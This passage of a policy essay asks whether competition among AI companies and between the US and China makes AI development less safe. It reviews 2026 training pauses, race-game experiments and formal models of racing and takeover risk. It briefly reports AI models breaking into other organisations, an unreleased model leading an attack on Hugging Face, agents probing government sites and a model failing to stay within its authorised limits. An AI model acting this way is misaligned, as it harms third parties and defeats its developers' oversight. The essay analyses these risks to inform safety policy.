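Companies can slow down alone despite competition, as OpenAI and Anthropic both did in the second half of 2026. Axios reported that Altman said the attack on Hugging Face had forced OpenAI to pause its own training. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company stopped reinforcement learning aimed at products for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had suspended outside tests of its models' hacking skills and halted some of its riskier training tasks for several weeks.

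OpenAI also reserved the full hacking abilities of GPT-6 Astra for a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). In late September it paused training of its latest models again and said it would resume only when confident in additional safeguards, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026). Days later, news broke that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

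It is unclear whether the September pause has ended. OpenAI's *Safety*, the company's list of posts, shows that it introduced a product called GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November. This does not show that the pause has ended, because a company can keep selling models it has already trained. A pause in training may therefore cost a developer little revenue at first, and customers may hardly notice until the next model is late.

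The costs are hard to put into money. According to Constantin, OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to its computing costs where it applies, a substantial and continuing expense. OpenAI says its pause in training and evaluation put it at a competitive disadvantage, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of a company post. The two-week pause probably shortened OpenAI's lead over the companies behind it by at most about two weeks, and perhaps by less, since researchers could do other work in the meantime.

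No agreement obliged rivals to match these pauses, so a company can clearly hold back on its own for weeks at a time. The pauses are weaker evidence about whether competition had made the companies careless beforehand. Both developers had just discovered that their models had broken into other organisations. Another break-in could have brought lawsuits, angry customers and new laws, so a monopolist would also have had good reasons to stop.

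OpenAI resumed its hacking tests soon after the puzzling outage in early July, before the attack, but stopped some training for two weeks once the attack was public. The company knew much more by then, so the comparison is imperfect, but its competitors were no less of a threat. The differences were that there was more evidence of danger and more people were watching. This suggests that competitive pressure matters most while a warning is still ambiguous and managers can tell themselves the problem is probably minor.

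The cancelled release looks like the most expensive decision, because OpenAI had already paid to train the model and gave up whatever it would have earned. But a model that exceeds its authority is also a poor product, since a business that asks an agent to tidy its files does not want it exploring the payroll system. Competition for customers can therefore encourage caution when a fault would hurt them. It gives much less protection when the damage would fall on people who aren't customers, as it did at Hugging Face.

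OpenAI has since asked others to share the burden. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any advanced reinforcement learning run. OpenAI later proposed common limits on how far models may exceed human abilities. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards at each new threshold, but OpenAI left open where the first threshold should be and how a developer would pass the check. It also decided to publish how well its models predict text over time, as one common measure of progress. These steps are consistent with OpenAI having found it expensive to slow down alone, but also with it wanting its rivals to wait while it repairs its own systems.

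### People playing at a race

Company decisions always have several possible causes, which is why researchers have tried reproducing the race in a game. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited 338 people online and matched them in pairs. Each player ran an imaginary company and chose in every round between Safe development, which moved the company forward 1 step, and Unsafe development, which moved it 1.5. The choice also paid something straight away, in points:

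| | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Player chooses Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Player chooses Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds. From the fifth round on, each had a 20% chance of being the last, so the average race lasted nine rounds. The player in front at the end won 100 points, and tied players split the prize. The winner, or both players after a tie, then risked a setback that wiped out everything they had earned. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by the group's maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%.

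These rules strongly favour being slightly less careful than the other player. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds and the maximum risk is 90%. Two players who always choose Safe tie and get 59 points each. If one of them chooses Unsafe once, she wins the whole prize and her total is 110.4 points, with a 10% chance of losing it all. Her average is then about 99 points, while the other player gets less than 9.

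Before collecting the data, the researchers predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They found no difference. They also predicted that players who were more willing to take risks, as measured separately, would choose Unsafe more often, but the data did not support this either. They added the 10% group later.

They then looked for other patterns in the data. The clearest was that players tended to copy their rivals. For a player who was level in the race and had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. Players who chose Unsafe in the first round also tended to do so later.

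The finding in the paper's title, "Falling behind drives unsafe development," is weaker, and the title overstates it. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step of disadvantage raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. This result only just passed the usual test of statistical significance (p = 0.048), and it failed when the researchers left out players' first choices (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimates point slightly the other way.

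Players may also have chosen the Unsafe option because of the game's rules rather than out of fear. A player who finished behind never faced the setback, so anyone who expected to lose could take the better-paid Unsafe option without risk unless they caught up. A real company has no such protection, because its models can escape or help criminals even when it is far behind.

More importantly, the experimenters varied the risk but kept the competition the same. Every participant had a rival, so the results show how people behave in a race but not whether racing makes them careless. Testing that would require a comparison group who developed the same technology alone, with the same payments and risks.

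Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that their main findings are associations they had not planned to test, and that these do not establish cause. They also point out that players risked only their own winnings, whereas an AI accident can hurt other people. That could make real companies less careful than the volunteers, but regulators, reputations and employees who object could make them more careful. Han received funding from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with existential risks whose president responded to OpenAI's competitor clause when it came out.

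### Language models in the same game

Fernández Domingos and Han then joined a larger team that gave the game to language models. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) tested seven models in races with two to five players. They first checked whether the models understood the game, using 41 questions about the rules, the payments and the state of the race.

Models could often recite the rules while losing track of the race or miscalculating what a choice was worth. When the researchers supplied the correct arithmetic or changed a model's answer labels, its later choices could change even though the rules had not, so some of what looks like strategy in these games is a reaction to wording. Models that chose Unsafe about equally often could also differ in how they reacted to the risk, their rival or their position.

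Adding more players had no consistent effect across the models. Even a consistent effect would have been difficult to interpret, because the payoffs change with the number of players. In each round the companies share 4 points in proportion to their speed, and each company that chooses Safe loses 1 point. When everyone chooses Safe, each of two companies gains 1 point (4/2 − 1), but each of five loses 0.2 (4/5 − 1). Adding a rival therefore also reduces the industry's total earnings, which need not happen in real life.

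Neither study reliably shows how much competition affects a company. The experiment with people gives some support to the modest idea that carelessness spreads. If it does, visible safeguards might spread too, and Anthropic assumes something similar when it promises to copy cheap improvements from competitors. The experiment with language models provides almost no evidence about companies, because the models' choices change with the wording.

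### Other reasons to hurry

Pressure from investors can make a company rush even if it has no rivals. Axios calls the construction of AI infrastructure the most expensive bet of its kind in history and links roughly 40% of the American stock market to AI. A monopolist that had spent this heavily on data centres would still want to earn from them quickly. But it could probably persuade its investors to wait a little longer, since no rival would be taking its customers.

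A company's belief in its own mission can also make it less careful. Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused alone, they would lose influence over safety. People who think the world is better off with them in front will regard their own delays as dangerous. Competition strengthens this motive, but it also depends on how much they distrust their competitors. Unlike a company worried about revenue, one that acted purely on this motive would not mind losing to a rival it considered equally careful.

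Simple mistakes also explain much of what went wrong in the hacking tests. Competition may have left staff with less time to check for them, but the companies' incident reports don't establish whether it did.

The timing of shortened tests could help distinguish rivalry from investor pressure and error. If rivalry is responsible, developers should shorten their tests when they learn that a competitor is about to launch. If investor pressure is responsible, developers should shorten them before funding rounds and financial results. Errors should be spread more evenly over time and become rarer once a company has learned from them. Rivalry and investor pressure may still be hard to tell apart, because investors judge a company partly by comparing it with its rivals, so launches and funding rounds often affect each other.

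A rule that binds every company would be another test of whether competition makes them less careful. Companies that are careless only because of their rivals should welcome such a rule, and should spend more time on safety once it exists. In June 2026 Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, proposed requiring qualified outsiders to test the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research that speeds up the other three. The government could then block a release. He wrote that Anthropic would put substantial money behind its legislative proposal on testing. A company under real competitive pressure would do roughly the same. An established company might also like such a rule because it can afford the testing more easily than a newcomer, although Anthropic's own safety policy advises sparing smaller developers unnecessary costs.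 The companies' behavior under a binding rule would be better evidence than their support for one.

Anthropic has promised to delay a highly capable model if it has a significant lead and cannot yet argue convincingly that the model is safe. This promise offers a way to test its explanation that competition keeps it from slowing down. If Anthropic meets both conditions and goes ahead anyway, competition was not the real obstacle. The test is limited because Anthropic decides whether it is in the lead, and a company worried about its rivals can nearly always find one close behind.

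The most useful evidence would show how many weeks of testing a developer planned for each model, how many it carried out, who shortened the schedule, and what that person knew about rivals at the time. Developers could collect this easily, and an outside evaluator with an employee's access could ask to see it.

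## What models of a race between companies show

Formal models can show how fast companies would develop AI without rivals. But the companies in them are hypothetical, and are assumed to know the odds they face and care only about their assigned payoffs.

Each of the models below is solved for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player would gain by changing only their own choice. In the first version of the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, the equilibrium is for both developers to hurry.

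### Teams that trade safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of this kind, in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team receives a random skill level between 0 and a maximum, μ, then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its skill minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The chance of disaster depends only on the winner's safety level. If that level is 0.7, the winner's AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

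A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the rival. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't mind who succeeds, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When the maximum skill, μ, is large, differences in skill usually decide the race, and a team gains little by cutting its precautions.

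Suppose two teams, with μ = 1 and *e* = 1, both choose a safety level of 0.8, and neither knows its own skill or the other's. If one team cut its level to 0.79, its chance of winning would rise by about one percentage point. A win is worth 0.8 to it, so it would gain 0.008. It would also lose 0.005, because its AI would be slightly more dangerous in the half of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain is larger than the loss, so the team has reason to make the cut, and the other team reasons in the same way. The gain from a further cut falls to the level of the loss only when both teams have reached a safety level of 0.5, which leaves a 50% chance of disaster.

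With *n* teams, the same reasoning gives a safety level of μ/(*en*), or complete safety if that figure is 1 or more. Adding teams lowers safety in this case because each team expects to win less often and so has less to lose by making its own victory dangerous. Greater enmity lowers safety because each team gains more by keeping a rival from winning.

Knowing the rival's skill can also do harm. If both teams know everyone's skill, the more skilled team always wins, but how careful it can be depends on the size of its lead. With *e* = 1, a team that leads by 0.3 can choose a safety level of only 0.3. If it chose a higher level, the other team could win by taking fewer precautions and still have some chance of building an AI that works. Two teams that know they are equally skilled take no precautions. With half the enmity, a lead of 0.3 allows a safety level of 0.6, because the weaker team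 would rather accept a fair chance that its rival succeeds than win with a very dangerous AI.

The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster when μ = 1:

| | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
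| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In every row of the table, teams are safest when they know nobody's skill, including their own. Which of the other two conditions is safer depends on enmity. When enmity is low, teams that know everyone's skill can be safer than teams that know only their own. Adding teams usually raises the risk, but it can lower it when each team knows only its own skill and skill matters a great deal. With μ = 5 and *e* = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five, because only unskilled teams take risks and an unskilled team rarely beats four others.

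*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) qualifies the result about knowledge. In its model, openness can raise or lower the danger, because rivals compete harder when they discover they are close and less when they discover they are far apart.

The teams in the model could be companies or states. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust "between nations and groups", and their equations treat the two the same way. Someone who blames companies can point to the number of teams, while someone who blames governments can point to enmity, which may well be greater between Washington and Beijing than between OpenAI and Anthropic. The table doesn't settle which of them is right, because two bitter enemies are somewhat safer than five milder rivals if nobody knows any team's skill, and about equally dangerous if everybody knows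 every team's skill.

The weakest assumption is that each team chooses its safety level only once. Under this assumption, a team can't slow down partway through the race, see whether its rival does the same, and speed up again if it doesn't. Real developers can change speed, as the pauses of 2026 showed.

### Two firms that can respond to each other

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms develop AI at speeds they can change at any moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). A safety threshold, which represents progress in alignment research or in the readiness of institutions, rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no risk while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Once that firm is above it, a disaster can happen at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits.

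A firm's profit grows with its own capability at rate α and shrinks with its rival's capability at rate β. Since α is larger than β, both firms' profits grow if they advance at the same pace. The firms also value future profits less than present ones, discounting them at rate *r*.

Suppose both firms start at the threshold, and the hazard above it is a constant λ. The firms can pace, which means that both move at speed *g* and stay level with safety. Their profits then grow at rate *g*(α − β) and they run no risk. For each unit of current profit, the standard formula for a growing income gives a value of

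1 / (*r* − *g*(α − β)).

If both race instead, their profits grow at the faster rate α − β, but the hazard reduces the value of the future in the same way as extra discounting does. Racing is therefore worth

1 / (*r* + λ − (α − β)).

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when its denominator is no larger, and this condition simplifies to

λ ≥ (1 − *g*)(α − β).

The left side is the risk that pacing avoids, and the right side is the growth it gives up. If *g* = 0.5 and α − β = 0.10, pacing is at least as good as racing once the hazard reaches 0.05 per year. With *r* = 0.15, pacing is worth 10 times current annual profit. Racing is worth 14.3 times at a hazard of 0.02, 10 times at 0.05 and 7.7 times at 0.08.

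This calculation compares two outcomes in which both firms do the same thing. It doesn't show what each firm will do when it is free to choose. The hazard at which joint pacing becomes the better outcome is also the lowest at which it can last as an equilibrium, since below that point either firm would do better to break away and race. Joint racing, however, remains an equilibrium until the hazard exceeds (1 − *g*)α, which is higher because it does not subtract β. A firm whose rival will race whatever happens suffers from the rival's progress anyway, so slowing down costs it the full growth from its own capability. With α = 0.3 and β = 0.2, this second cut-off is 0.15:

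| Hazard per year | Better for both firms | What can last |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.05 | Racing | Racing only |
| 0.05 to 0.15 | Pacing | Racing or pacing |
| Above 0.15 | Pacing | Pacing, but not permanent racing by both |

In the middle row, both firms would be better off pacing, and neither would stop pacing while it expected the other to respond. But if both expect a race, they will still race. Above 0.15, the prospect of losing everything rules out a permanent race, even without a law. Competing firms can therefore sometimes restrain themselves in this model, contrary to a common claim.

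The top row counts against the view that rivalry is to blame. At a hazard of 0.04 a year, the chance of disaster within 20 years is about 55%, yet both firms would turn down a binding contract to pace at the threshold, because racing is worth more to each of them. The problem in this case is that the firms count only their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms which also counted society's losses would pace more readily.

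Starting late also makes restraint harder. With the same figures and a hazard of 0.08, two evenly matched firms already above the threshold will pause together only if safety can catch up within about 2.3 years. If it would take longer, they do better to keep racing and accept the risk.

### Why hidden models make pacing harder

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm sees its rival's progress only after a lag, which represents the time between internal use and release. A firm that cheats can build a lead by racing unobserved throughout the lag. Once the rival finds out and starts racing too, both move at full speed, so the cheater keeps its lead. A longer lag therefore increases the benefit of cheating.

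In the example with α = 0.3, β = 0.2, *g* = 0.5 and *r* = 0.15, pacing can last at a hazard of 0.06 a year only if the lag is no longer than about a year. At a hazard of 0.08, the lag can be up to about 3.1 years, because a company that cheats has more to fear from the race that follows. At 0.15 or above, pacing can last however long the lag is. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators inside the companies could shorten the lag. This is a stronger argument for Amodei's proposal than the hope that evaluators will catch every dangerous model.

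This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, in whose model knowledge of rivals often raises the danger. The results differ because a team in the older model can use that knowledge only to decide how far to cut its own precautions, while a firm in the newer one can use it to check that its rival is moving at the same pace, and can threaten to race if it isn't. Openness therefore probably helps companies that are trying to slow down together, but may harm companies that have already decided to race and discover they are nearly level.

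Fudenberg and Koh also assume that a hidden model creates no risk until the firm deploys it. The attack on Hugging Face, led by an unreleased model, is a counterexample. If hidden models are dangerous too, a secret race puts everyone at risk sooner, including the firm that started it. That might discourage some cheating, but any cheating that did occur would be more dangerous.

The results depend mainly on the model's assumptions about the threshold. Both firms know exactly where it is, face no risk below it, and cannot make it rise faster by spending more on safety. In reality, nobody knows where such a threshold would lie, and two firms that placed it differently could each believe that they were pacing and the other was racing. The results also cover only two players, which Fudenberg and Koh describe as firms, although they think the analysis might apply to the United States and China.

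### A takeoff with numbers attached

The models so far show the direction of various causes' effects. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to calculate how much each cause contributes. The paper is an unreviewed working paper. Gan, its only author, is an economist at Texas A&M University who used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra and to write the code, and who takes responsibility for the result. The central inputs are judgements by the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes AI forecasts and policy proposals.

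Those judgements come from an illustration in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. It covers what Gan calls the takeoff, the period from when AI can fully automate coding to when it outperforms top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. The group supposes that this period would last 18 months if three companies worked at full speed, with a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. It thinks that regulation based on assessments of each company's risk could cut that chance to around 40%. The group says it is highly uncertain and offers the figures "for the sake of example".

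Gan builds a detailed calibration around these figures and reuses it in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which is about two countries. In it, a lab's computing power doubles every six months. At full speed, the lab spends 50% of that power on making models more capable, 5% on safety research and the rest on serving customers. Research speeds up as models improve, so the second half of the climb in capability takes about 3 of the 18 months, and Gan puts three quarters of the danger in that half of the climb.

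Running a capable model creates some danger every month, and training a stronger one creates more with each step up in capability. Safety research lowers both dangers for all later models. In the calibration, a year of research at the usual rate cuts all later danger to about 36% of what it would have been. A slower lab therefore has more safety knowledge when it reaches each new level of capability, but it also spends longer exposed to the danger from its existing models. If safety research didn't reduce the danger, slowing down would increase the total.

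The 36% figure depends on a rather shaky assumption that a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff would cut the risk from 75% to 40%. Gan uses this assumption to work out how productive safety research must be. But the AI Futures Project attributed the reduction to a system of regulation, including expensive safeguards and internal controls at the companies, rather than to a year of waiting.

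### The prize and the hazard externality

Three labs compete in this setting, and each chooses what share of its computing power to spend on capability research. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out all three. If there is none, every lab keeps an ordinary business, and one also wins a prize for commercial leadership, worth half of the industry's total value. Arriving early improves a lab's chance of winning the prize but doesn't guarantee it. A lab one year ahead of two level rivals has a 55% chance, compared with a third if all three are level.

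In a race between three labs, one that takes an extra month would lose about 0.25% of its expected payoff because the money arrives later, and about 2.5% because its odds of winning the prize fall. The delay would make the takeoff safer, but the lab creates only a third of the industry's danger, so delaying alone would reduce the hazard by only a third as much as a delay by all three. The delay is worthwhile to the lab only if a month's delay by everyone would cut the total hazard of the takeoff by at least 0.083.

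If a common rule delays all three labs by a month, no lab's odds of winning get worse, and everyone benefits from the full reduction in danger. The delay is then worthwhile if it cuts the total hazard by as little as 0.0025, about a thirty-third of the cut needed when one lab delays alone.

So two forces make competing labs go faster than a common rule would. One is the contest for the prize. The other is the hazard externality, which arises because a lab ignores the danger its speed creates for the other two. Gan removes these forces separately:

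| | Share of computing power for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Hazard externality removed, contest remains | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| Contest removed, hazard externality remains | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |

The common rule removes 69 percentage points of risk. If the contest is removed first, it accounts for 63 of those points, or 91%. If the hazard externality is removed first, the contest accounts for only 39%. The average over the two orders is 65%. The order matters for the same reason as in the invented example of careless practice and rivalry.

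The split also depends heavily on the starting risk. When Gan repeats the exercise with a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed, the contest accounts for 69% of the difference if it is counted first and 20% if it is counted second. The average is 44%, so the hazard externality becomes the larger factor. A longer takeoff changes the split much less. If full speed takes 36 months, the contest's average share is 69%.

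The common rule in the table is close to a ban on capability research. The labs still reach the end of the takeoff because their computing power doubles every six months, growing nearly 3,000-fold over 69 months. Companies seem unlikely to keep buying chips at that rate to sell the services of models that barely improve. A milder rule, which may delay the end of the takeoff by no more than a year, still leaves a 47% chance of catastrophe.

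### Restraint by one lab and more spending on safety

If one of the three labs cuts its capability research to 0.06% of its computing power and the others remain free to choose, the others cut theirs from 50% to 35% because they face less competition. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction the same limit would achieve if it applied to all three labs. Most of the fall follows directly from the assumption that each lab creates a third of the danger. If the other two had not reacted, the risk would still have fallen to about 61%.

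Even this modest effect is uncertain, because Gan finds that when one lab slows slightly, rivals could speed up if the prize is small compared with their ordinary business. The model leaves out other things a careful company might achieve, such as persuading a government to adopt a common rule or developing a safeguard that others copy.

Requiring every lab to do more safety research works better. If each must devote 25% of its computing power to safety research instead of 5%, the risk during a race falls from 75% to 53.6%. The labs undo part of the benefit by going faster, because a safer technology makes each month of delay less valuable. They raise capability research from 50% of their computing power to 75%, the most the requirement allows. If the labs must also follow a common rule on speed, the risk falls to 4.1%. Gan expects the voluntary safety accord that six companies signed at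 the White House in September 2026 to do little to slow the labs, since it sets no limit on speed.

By these figures, developers' practices matter more than the paper's emphasis on the contest suggests. A requirement that leaves the race untouched removes 21 points of risk, slightly more than one lab removes by almost giving up capability research. The 65% average is the contest's share of the extra risk from racing when safety spending stays at 5%, not its share of all the danger from AI. The calculation doesn't compare it with the share due to careless testing.

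### Whether more companies mean more danger

In Gan's baseline, the chance of catastrophe is 53% when two labs race, 75% with three and 81% with four. Each additional lab gives the others one more competitor to take the prize from and a smaller share of the danger to worry about. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*. In their model, dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts resources from safety towards speed. Above a certain market size, firms race even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off.

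These results support mergers, or at least having fewer developers, but Armstrong and colleagues found conditions in which having more teams was safer. A merged developer would also have nobody to notice its mistakes, a drawback not included in these calculations.

Gan's other way of ending the race is for every lab to publish its findings about capability immediately. All three would then work from the same frontier, and none could get ahead. Each lab's research would also speed up the others, so each would face the full danger from its own work. In the model, the labs then slow to the same pace as under the common rule. Gan concedes that in reality labs publish late and leave much out, and that foreign rivals would read the findings too. Publication would also give criminals the means to build dangerous AI systems. The model doesn't include this risk because the only catastrophe it covers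 is losing control of AI.

### What the labs believe

Gan assumes the speed of the race, with labs spending 50% of their computing power on capability research, instead of deriving it from evidence about the prize. Gan then calculates how strongly the prize must reward speed to make labs spend that much. Impatience and the hazard externality explain less than a tenth of the pressure required, so Gan attributes the rest to the contest. That remainder would also include anything else that makes real companies hurry, such as investors, a sense of mission or a government that wants to beat China.

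Optimism about the risk would lead to the same outcome. The labs in the model know that racing carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, so only a very attractive prize could make them race, but real managers act on what they believe the risk to be. According to Gan, if the risk at full speed were below about 11.8%, three labs would race at least this fast even if arriving first won them nothing. By the same arithmetic, a single lab with no rivals would do so if it put the risk below about 4%. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the danger at 5 to 10%, although those estimates are not specifically about a full-speed takeoff.

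So a monopolist that wrongly thought AI was fairly safe could behave exactly like the racing labs in the model. If some real companies underestimate the danger in this way, better evidence of it might slow them more than ending competition would.

Each of these models can produce a dangerous race without a foreign government. Companies competing for profits in one country, under one set of laws, can develop AI much faster than they would if they set the pace together. The speed of American developers is therefore weak evidence that pressure from China is driving them, since rivalry among the Americans could produce the same speed. A claim that China is driving them requires separate evidence, such as a company changing its plans, or a regulator holding back, because of a Chinese model.

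The models cannot show that domestic competition is the larger source of danger in practice. The model by Armstrong and colleagues could describe either companies or countries. Gan's paper on labs includes no foreign rival, while the one on countries assumes each country has a single developer. A fair comparison would need a model of both races, and a measure of what a month's lead is worth to a company and to a government. Comparing a company's share of customers before and after a rival's launch should partly show what a lead is worth to it. There is far less evidence for governments, because much of what they would hope to gain from a lead is military and has never been tested.

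## Whether the United States and China are racing, and how that reaches developers

Two governments that both want better AI are racing only if each speeds up because of the other and both are after the same goal. China is not racing if it would build the same data centres even if the United States did not exist. And if one country wants a machine that outthinks people while the other wants better factories, both can succeed.

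Ferguson (2026), a historian at the Hoover Institution, assumes that the United States and China are racing. He describes two "barely controlled" AI races, one between a handful of companies and one between two superpowers. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) reproduces a passage in which sceptics argue that a race "needs at least two competitors trying to win". People disagree partly because they have different goals in mind. The two countries could be racing for better chips without racing for AGI.

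### What Beijing wants

Chan (2026), a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI. He thinks they want a general-purpose technology that improves many industries. One of his main examples is the national "AI Plus" initiative, which promotes AI in manufacturing, healthcare, drug discovery, education and government services. Transformer adds that the initiative never mentions AGI or superintelligence. China's Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, does promise to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", but that wording is mild for a country racing to build AGI. The Chinese term also translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", so the commitment may be even weaker than the English suggests.

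Chinese companies' lower spending also suggests that China is not racing to build AGI. Chan says Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. But this evidence is weaker than it looks, because Chinese labs have less capital and US export controls restrict sales to China of the best chips and the machines that make them. A country that badly wanted AGI but couldn't buy the chips might spend just as little.

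Beijing's own choices are better evidence of whether it is racing. Washington eventually allowed Nvidia to sell China the H200, a powerful AI chip, but the Chinese government then made companies seek approval to buy it. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin cites remarks by Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, suggesting that Nvidia had sold none. A government racing to AGI would probably have let its labs have the chips, but Beijing seems to have cared more about building up Chinese chipmakers. It has also made no concerted effort to centralise the country's computing power, a step Transformer considers necessary for a serious state-led AGI project.

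There is evidence on the other side too. The chief executives of several Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba, have said they want to build AGI. *Beware the hubris of an AI narrative* (Wong, 2025) reports that President Xi called on China in April 2025 to "secure a competitive edge in AI", though he did not name the United States. Williams (2025), writing in The Washington Quarterly, describes a strategy to make China the leading power in science and technology. According to Chan, AI for robots is a key target of a new $138 billion state venture fund.

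China also wants AI for its armed forces. Anthropic says Chinese military strategists hope to use it to catch up with the US military and eventually surpass it. It also says the army already buys commercial systems, including DeepSeek models that coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a Cairo Review essay from about a year earlier, says the companies building China's most advanced models are civilian and have little or no connection to the military. Both claims could be true, because DeepSeek publishes its weights and an army can use them without the company's help.

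China is competing hard, but there is little sign that its government is trying to reach AGI as fast as possible. That could change. Graylin thinks Chinese labs compete mostly with one another, but concedes that the state can redirect them when it sees a critical national interest. Beijing's present plans are a poor guide to what it would do if it thought an American company was about to build superintelligence.

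### What Washington wants

American officials say the United States is in a race. The AI Action Plan describes "a race to achieve global dominance" and compares it to the space race. Arbel and Tokson quote Vice President Vance's worry that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." They also quote Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, who told the armed forces to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

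Some wanted the government to go further. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, proposed a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build AGI. Vandenbroeck writes that the incoming Trump administration also touted an "AI Manhattan Project". The Action Plan instead left development to private companies and promised to remove obstacles, speed up construction and buy more AI for the government.

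The US government has acted less consistently than it has talked. President Biden's officials restricted chip exports in October 2022 and later tightened the rules several times. Some of them came to believe that whichever country built AGI first would gain lasting dominance. Transformer cites a January 2025 Axios report that said every move was meant "to keep China from beating us to the AI punch". By that account, the United States was racing for AGI, whether or not China was.

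Under Trump the American goal became less clear. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". David Sacks, then the White House official responsible for AI, said the United States would win if the world ran on American technology. Phenomenal World (2025) links the new emphasis on exports to technology companies that wanted customers abroad. That emphasis also explains why the administration allowed H200 sales to China, which would make little sense if it believed that whichever country reached AGI first would dominate the other. By September 2026 the White House was speaking of "super intelligence" in its dealings with China, so the goal may have changed again.

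The answer therefore depends on the prize:

| Prize | United States | China | Is each speeding up because of the other? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI | Biden's officials wanted it first; Trump's have disagreed | Some companies want it; national plans barely mention it | Washington has; Beijing shows little sign of it |
| Worldwide use of its AI | A central aim under Trump | An aim of companies and, increasingly, the state | Partly, but companies would seek customers anyway |
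| Advanced chips | Wants to stay ahead and limit China's supply | Wants to stop depending on American technology | Yes |
| Military AI | Hegseth calls it a race | Strategists hope to overtake the US military | Probably |

The evidence is clearest for chips. Chan says the first Trump administration's measures against Huawei and advanced chipmaking machines, and Biden's export controls, put China's chip programme "into high gear". Nvidia held 90% or more of China's AI chip market before 2023, but Chinese companies supplied 41% of it in 2025. Anthropic objects that China launched its main chip funds years before the controls. It also cites an estimate that Huawei will produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

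These claims are largely compatible. The programme already existed, and American pressure accelerated it. Chinese chipmakers gained a large share of a market that Nvidia could no longer serve freely, but their output was still small. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) finds a similar pattern in software, where restrictions made AI development in China more expensive and less certain, while Chinese companies turned to models that need less computing power. Washington meant to slow China down and may have done so for now, while also giving China a reason to build an industry that American controls cannot reach.

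### Two views of an American lead

Arbel and Tokson's first argument against racing is that AI has no finish line like the Moon landing in the space race. They argue that a country could make a temporary lead permanent only by conquering its rival, destroying its ability to do AI research or threatening it with annihilation. Otherwise, the rival eventually catches up.

Whoever is behind catches up partly because the leader's advances spread, which spares rivals some of the research. In 2017 Google published the transformer, the design behind modern language models, and OpenAI, then a small lab, used it to overtake Google. DeepSeek built smaller versions of R1 on Meta's Llama, and after R1 came out, Meta reportedly set up engineering "war rooms" to work out how DeepSeek had done it. Labs can also use distillation, which means training one model on another's answers.

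Arbel and Tokson also doubt that being first would bring lasting profits. Customers can switch easily between similar models, and many care more about cost or reliability than about having the most capable one. Arbel and Tokson think an American lead is worth having, but only about as valuable as a lead in other important industries. Governments still regulate drugs and cars, even though the companies that make them compete abroad.

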